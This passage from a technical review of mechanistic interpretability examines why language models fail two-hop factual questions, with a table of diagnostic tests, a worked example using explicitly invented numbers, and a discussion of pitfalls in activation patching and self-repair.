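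The researchers next trained both models on related tasks in sequence and tested them on chains that combined the tasks. When the training sequence gradually mixed the earlier tasks with new ones, ALBERT did about as well as a version trained on the full task from the start. BERT still did worse than a BERT trained on the full task from the start. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's first shortcut had become entrenched. But they didn't alter the attention patterns to see whether the answers changed, and they say causal tests are still needed to confirm that ALBERT's heads work through the chain in a loop.

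### Why a shortcut can look like specialisation

BERT's attention to a single token is a sharp, regular pattern, and researchers often label heads based on such patterns. The other measures of specialisation can also mislead. Suppose a head in a language model attends to "Imagine" and directly raises the score of "Yoko Ono" because the two often appear together in the training text. On the question about the performer's spouse, a probe could recover the right answer from the head's output. Removing the head might make the model fail, and restoring it would make the model answer correctly again. A researcher could easily mistake it for the head that completes the second hop.

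If the question is where the performer of "Imagine" was born, the same head may still raise the score of "Yoko Ono". That answer now competes with the correct one, "Liverpool", as head B's did in the sum. A model can therefore have heads that seem to cover every step of a familiar question and still fail on a new combination of steps, because some of those heads only supplied a familiar answer.

A correct answer is weak evidence of a chained lookup, since a direct association would produce it too. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model answered from only part of the description, but an answer memorised for the full question would pass that filter.

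In Lin and colleagues' arithmetic data, a quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems (0.75⁴) contain no subtracted variable. A model can solve all of these with a shortcut, adding signed numbers. An overall score of about 40% could easily be mistaken for step-by-step reasoning that succeeds two times in five. Breaking the results down by subtracted variables showed that the model was nearly always right on one group of problems and almost always wrong on most of the others.

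## Experiments that tell the causes apart

A wrong answer to the question about "Imagine" fits all five explanations. A successful repair often fits several too, because repairs such as memory injection change more than one thing. To separate the causes, experiments have to change one thing at a time, and the expected effect of each change should differ between explanations.

### What each cause predicts

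Six tests on the same failed run would go a long way:

1. Probe for Lennon at the song title and again at "is".
2. Strengthen the model's own Lennon signal at the title without changing its direction.
3. Replace the Lennon signal at "is" with an equally strong one from a prompt that names him, which is the form later layers should expect.
4. Move the vector at "is" to an earlier layer, as in back-patching.
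5. Impose the attention weights of a successful run on a similar question, while the heads go on copying the failed run's own values.
6. Remove the heads that add most to the wrong answer's score.

| Test | Weak transfer | Late arrival | Wrong form | Fixed attention | Rival heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the title, then at "is" | Clear, then faint | Late at both | Clear at both | Clear, then faint | Clear at both |
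| Strengthen the signal | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | May help |
| Replace the signal | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Move it to an earlier layer | Little effect | Helps | Helps if the lower layers accept this form | Little effect | May help |
| Impose attention | Helps if the weak signal should have redirected a head | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps if it also redirects the rivals |
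| Remove rival heads | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

The entries describe pure cases, in which only one thing is wrong. Real failures will be less tidy.

Weak transfer and fixed attention give the same probe result, but strengthening the signal should separate them. Doubling the signal helps a head that attends to the title but picks up too little, whereas a head that attends somewhere else still misses most of the signal. The two causes are hardest to tell apart when the bridge signal itself should have redirected the head, as in Guo and colleagues' three-layer model.

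Removing rival heads is the most specific of the six experiments. If the network never computed "Yoko Ono", removing the heads that promote "John Lennon" will usually just produce another wrong answer.

Some repairs described earlier would work under more than one explanation. A looped model could fix either late arrival or a mismatch of form. Retraining only the upper layers, as in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, adds no depth, but it could work whether the cause is a missing copy of the second fact, a mismatch of form or poorly directed attention.

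### A diagnosis with invented numbers

Suppose a 32-layer model knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, but completes "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" with "John Lennon". All results here are invented. A probe detects Lennon at the song title from layer 9 and at "is" from layer 15. When the model correctly answers the same question about "Heartbreak Hotel", the probe detects Elvis Presley just as early and clearly. This counts against late arrival, weak transfer and fixed attention, but doesn't rule them out, because a probe can detect a signal too faint for later layers to use.

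The researchers then intervene on the model and, after each change, subtract the score of "John Lennon" from that of "Yoko Ono". Without any changes, this margin is −2.0, so the model assigns "John Lennon" about 7.4 times (*e*²) the probability of "Yoko Ono".

| Change to the failed run | Margin (invented) | Control | Margin with control (invented) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Double the Lennon signal at the title | −1.9 | Double an equally large signal that the next head ignores | −2.0 |
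| Replace the Lennon signal at "is" in layer 15 | +1.1 | Use the standard vector for Elvis Presley | −2.2 |
| Move the vector at "is" from layer 15 to layer 8 | −1.6 | Move a vector from an unrelated question | −1.7 |
| Impose attention from the "Heartbreak Hotel" run | −1.9 | Impose attention from another failed run | −2.0 |
| Remove three heads that favour "John Lennon" | −0.8 | Remove three random heads from the same layers | −1.9 |

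Only the standard Lennon vector puts Yoko Ono ahead, making her about three times as probable as Lennon. The Presley vector doesn't help, so the gain depends on who the vector stands for. The layers above 15 seem to hold the fact about Lennon's marriage and to be able to use it, which suggests that the failure comes from the form of the model's own signal. Removing the three rival heads closes more than half of the gap, so competition probably makes the problem worse.

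The researchers should also ask the model where the performer of "Imagine" was born. If the standard vector now makes "Liverpool" more likely, the model is probably using it to look up the performer's birthplace. If the vector makes "Yoko Ono" more likely again, it has only supplied an association between two famous names.

The results would point to late arrival instead if the standard vector failed in layer 15 but succeeded in layer 8, and the model's own vector also succeeded once moved to layer 8. In practice, the hardest step is isolating the part of the vector at "is" that stands for Lennon, because the same vector also contains "spouse" and much else.

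### Strengthening the bridge signal in large models

Researchers have run a version of the strengthening test on ordinary factual questions. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, studied Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They looked for heads that carry the bridge to the answer, and scored each head by

*z*(first hop) + *z*(two-hop) − *z*(second hop),

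where each *z* is the head's estimated importance for that kind of question, relative to the other heads. The second-hop question names the bridge, so a head that only helps with the final lookup loses points. Kim and colleagues then removed the top candidates one at a time and kept those whose removal made the right answer less likely. Removing the heads that all five languages shared did 39 to 89 times as much damage to the answer's log probability as removing random heads from the same layers.

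For the main test, they took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. They multiplied the outputs of the shared heads by 1.25, 1.5 or 2 during the failed run. In the best case, this corrected 51.7% of the failures. They conclude that the model had stored the facts but gave too little weight to the computation that connects them.

This is some of the best evidence for weak transfer in large models, but competition from other heads could produce the same result. Doubling the output of heads that favour the right answer can overcome that competition even if the bridge arrived at normal strength. It also strengthens everything else those heads output. It is uncertain whether the shared heads carry the bridge, because only the language-specific heads had to pass a Patchscopes check. That check decoded the state of the whole layer and needed only one success.

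The questions were also a favourable selection. In Korean, for instance, Llama failed 4,639 questions whose separate facts it could recall, and it could answer only 519 of these (11%) in English. When a model fails the same question in both languages, the cause may be different.

### When Skills Fail to Compose

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested several of the explanations on one set of failures, which involved learned skills rather than stored facts. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 vectors inserted into the prompt and trained until the model performs one operation. The model's own weights stay fixed.

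Six of the skills transform strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Six more skills edit a record, for example by doubling a total or putting the surname first. The researchers tested both sets of skills on three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the digit skills on Gemma 3 1B as well. They always specified which skills to use and in what order, so the model didn't have to infer that the task had two steps.

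With both blocks in one prompt, average accuracy was 0.9% to 6.4% on digits and 1.1% to 7.6% on records, depending on the model. When the researchers ran the first skill and then gave its output to the model in a second call with the second skill, accuracy was 88.2% to 100%. The 88.2% figure includes one skill that failed to train properly, and it rises to 98.1% without that training run. Two calls involve more computation than one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of writing out the intermediate result.

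The models could sometimes do two operations at once. Each digit skill was trained alongside operations the model already knew, such as reversing the string, and median accuracy with these partners in one call was 100%. Retraining the skills alongside other learned skills on the two smaller Qwen models raised median accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3%. But replacing the partner with a separately trained block for the same operation reduced accuracy to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone. This looks like a mismatch of form, since a skill that worked with one version of an operation usually failed with another.

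The errors didn't point to a common cause. On digits, most outputs matched neither skill applied alone, but more matched the second skill than the first. On records, the first edit appeared in 60% to 72% of outputs and the second in 10% to 30%.

#### Attention that stays while the skill disappears

To test whether lost attention explains the failures, the researchers left a gap of 20 in the position numbers between a digit skill and its input, without adding any text. With this gap, 63 of 66 trained skills that had worked alone affected fewer than 20% of outputs.

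The researchers also looked for small sets of heads that a skill depends on. After the gap, these heads still gave the skill's block 90% to 100% of their usual attention, but the skill's effect appeared in at most 6% of outputs. This failure therefore can't be explained by these heads attending less to the block. The information the heads copied may have changed, or later layers may have stopped responding to it.

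Ordinary combined prompts have no such gap, and on them the same heads gave the first skill only 17% to 83% of their usual attention. This reduced attention could contribute to those failures. But a skill clearly depended on 16 or fewer heads in only 5 of 21 cases, and restoring the outputs of those heads raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

#### Copying in a working state

The researchers next copied the residual stream from a successful run into a failed one, in one layer. They copied it at the digits, at the equals sign before the answer, or at both. On the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, where a case is one pair of skills from one training run. In 18 of those 19, accuracy was also at least 10 points higher than when they copied from a run with the wrong first skill.

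These gains show that the later layers could often use a working state, but the copied state may have contained most of the answer. In 12 of the 19 cases, the state came from a run whose output determines the combined task's output. For example, one source run produced a string of zeros and ones that only needed flipping to give the combined task's answer.

The researchers had also chosen the source, layer and position separately for each case. When they fixed one choice per model and included the largest Qwen, the transplant beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases. This second test used the score of the first digit instead of the accuracy of the whole output, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

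Blocking attention was no more conclusive. To see whether the first skill would recover, the researchers stopped all later positions from attending to the second, but the first stayed lost in all 22 cases. The blocked skill still takes up 20 position numbers, so blocking it recreates the gap that had already disabled the skills. Blocking attention only in the early layers also failed in all 22 cases.

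The researchers found no local mechanism sufficient to explain the failures. They leave open the possibility that the cause is spread over many components or lies somewhere they didn't test. The result is a reason not to expect one fault behind all failures, but it applies only loosely to two-hop questions. A soft prompt is an unusual input, and ordinary text may not share its sensitivity to position numbers. The second skill also acts on a string of digits, so the model never has to look up a stored fact about a bridge entity.

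### How interventions can mislead

#### Dormant pathways

Researchers have to find the part of a vector that stands for Lennon before they can replace only that part. One common method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that copying the activation along it from another run changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a direction can change the answer by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

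Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. For an input *x*, it computes three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output always equals the third.

Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the run on 5 into the run on 1 changes the output to 5, as expected. But patching along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally also gives 5. The first number differs by 4 between the runs, and this patch adds half of that difference to each of the first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network ignores the difference in the first number, but the patch transfers part of it to the second number, which is normally 0 and does affect the output.

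Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the score difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they kept only the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix can read. Patching the MLP's whole activation increased the difference by 8%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 141%, 128% and 124%. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

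In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check would also reject valid directions. In the small network, the third number clearly carries the input, yet removing the part of its direction that the output step can't read makes the patch give 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patches in MLP layers changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each remove half of the original score difference would together change the answer.

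Wu and colleagues are right that failing this one check doesn't prove a direction false. The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. If copying everything the MLP computed leaves the answer unchanged, but copying one direction inside it changes the answer, that direction's effect is poor evidence of what the MLP normally contributes.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general explanation of how copying one direction can have a larger effect than copying the entire vector. For small changes, the effects of the separate parts add up to the effect of the entire vector. If the entire vector moves the score by 4 and one direction moves it by 10, the rest must move it by −6. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find the direction that moves the score by 10. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the trained direction typically scored two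 to three times as high as the entire vector.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole vector instead of maximising its own effect, most of the excess disappeared. The trained directions also had effects at places in the network where the researchers detected none from copying the whole vector, mostly by changing what later heads attended to. A trained "Lennon direction" could therefore seem to correct fixed attention by redirecting heads in a way the model never does on its own.

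#### Self-repair

Removing a component can change how others behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer caused another to contribute more. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary training text. The compensation varied greatly between prompts. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the removed head.

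"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identifies two mechanisms that partly compensate for removing an attention head. First, the network rescales the final vector to a standard size just before the output. Removing a head can make that vector smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Second, some MLP units normally cancel part of what a head writes, and they cancel less when the head is gone.

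Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the wrong answer, "John Lennon", and other components add 2 when it is removed. The score then falls by only 1, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head contributes little to the error. Overcompensation is even more misleading. If a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, "Yoko Ono", and other components add 4 when it is removed, the score rises by 1 and a useful head looks harmful.

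#### Searches and missing controls

The more layers, positions and strengths researchers try, the more likely one is to work by luck, so the back-patching repair rates that Biran and colleagues reported are only upper bounds.

A patch can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports a case in which copying a state from the correct source raised accuracy to 11.4%, but copying one from a run with the wrong skill raised it to 20.4%. Without the second measurement, the first gain would have looked like an effect of the correct skill.

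Random noise is a weaker control than a vector for the wrong skill or entity. Noise can push the network into a state that no real prompt produces, so almost any real vector will do better. A vector for Elvis Presley is as natural as one for Lennon and differs mainly in which person it represents.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that sets out to explain two-hop failures would need at least these controls:

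- It should use only questions for which the model knows both facts and can't guess the answer from part of the question. Kim and colleagues applied both conditions, which left Llama with 7,106 of 82,020 questions in Korean.
- It should choose layers, positions and strengths on one set of questions and report results on another. *When Skills Fail to Compose* used 300 examples to choose most of its interventions and 500 others to measure them. A separate measurement can also settle the choice, as the logit lens did for layer 5 in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.
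- It should repeat each patch with the wrong entity and with a different second relation, as in the invented diagnosis.
- It should compare any trained direction with a copy of the whole vector at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, the excess may come from the training.
- It should compare chosen heads with enough random sets from the same layers. With 100 random sets and nine skills to test, the smallest possible *p*-value after correction is 9/101, or 0.089, so no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers behind *When Skills Fail to Compose* noticed this before running the test and used 400.
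- It should run the intervention code once without changing anything. In the same study, doing so still altered 5% to 11% of the output texts, because the code grouped the prompts differently.
- It should repeat each removal with the later components held at their original outputs. The difference from an ordinary removal shows how much those components respond to the loss, including any self-repair.
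- It should run all six tests on the same failures, and on successful questions too. A change that corrects 20 failures and spoils 20 correct answers has probably only shifted the model's guesses.
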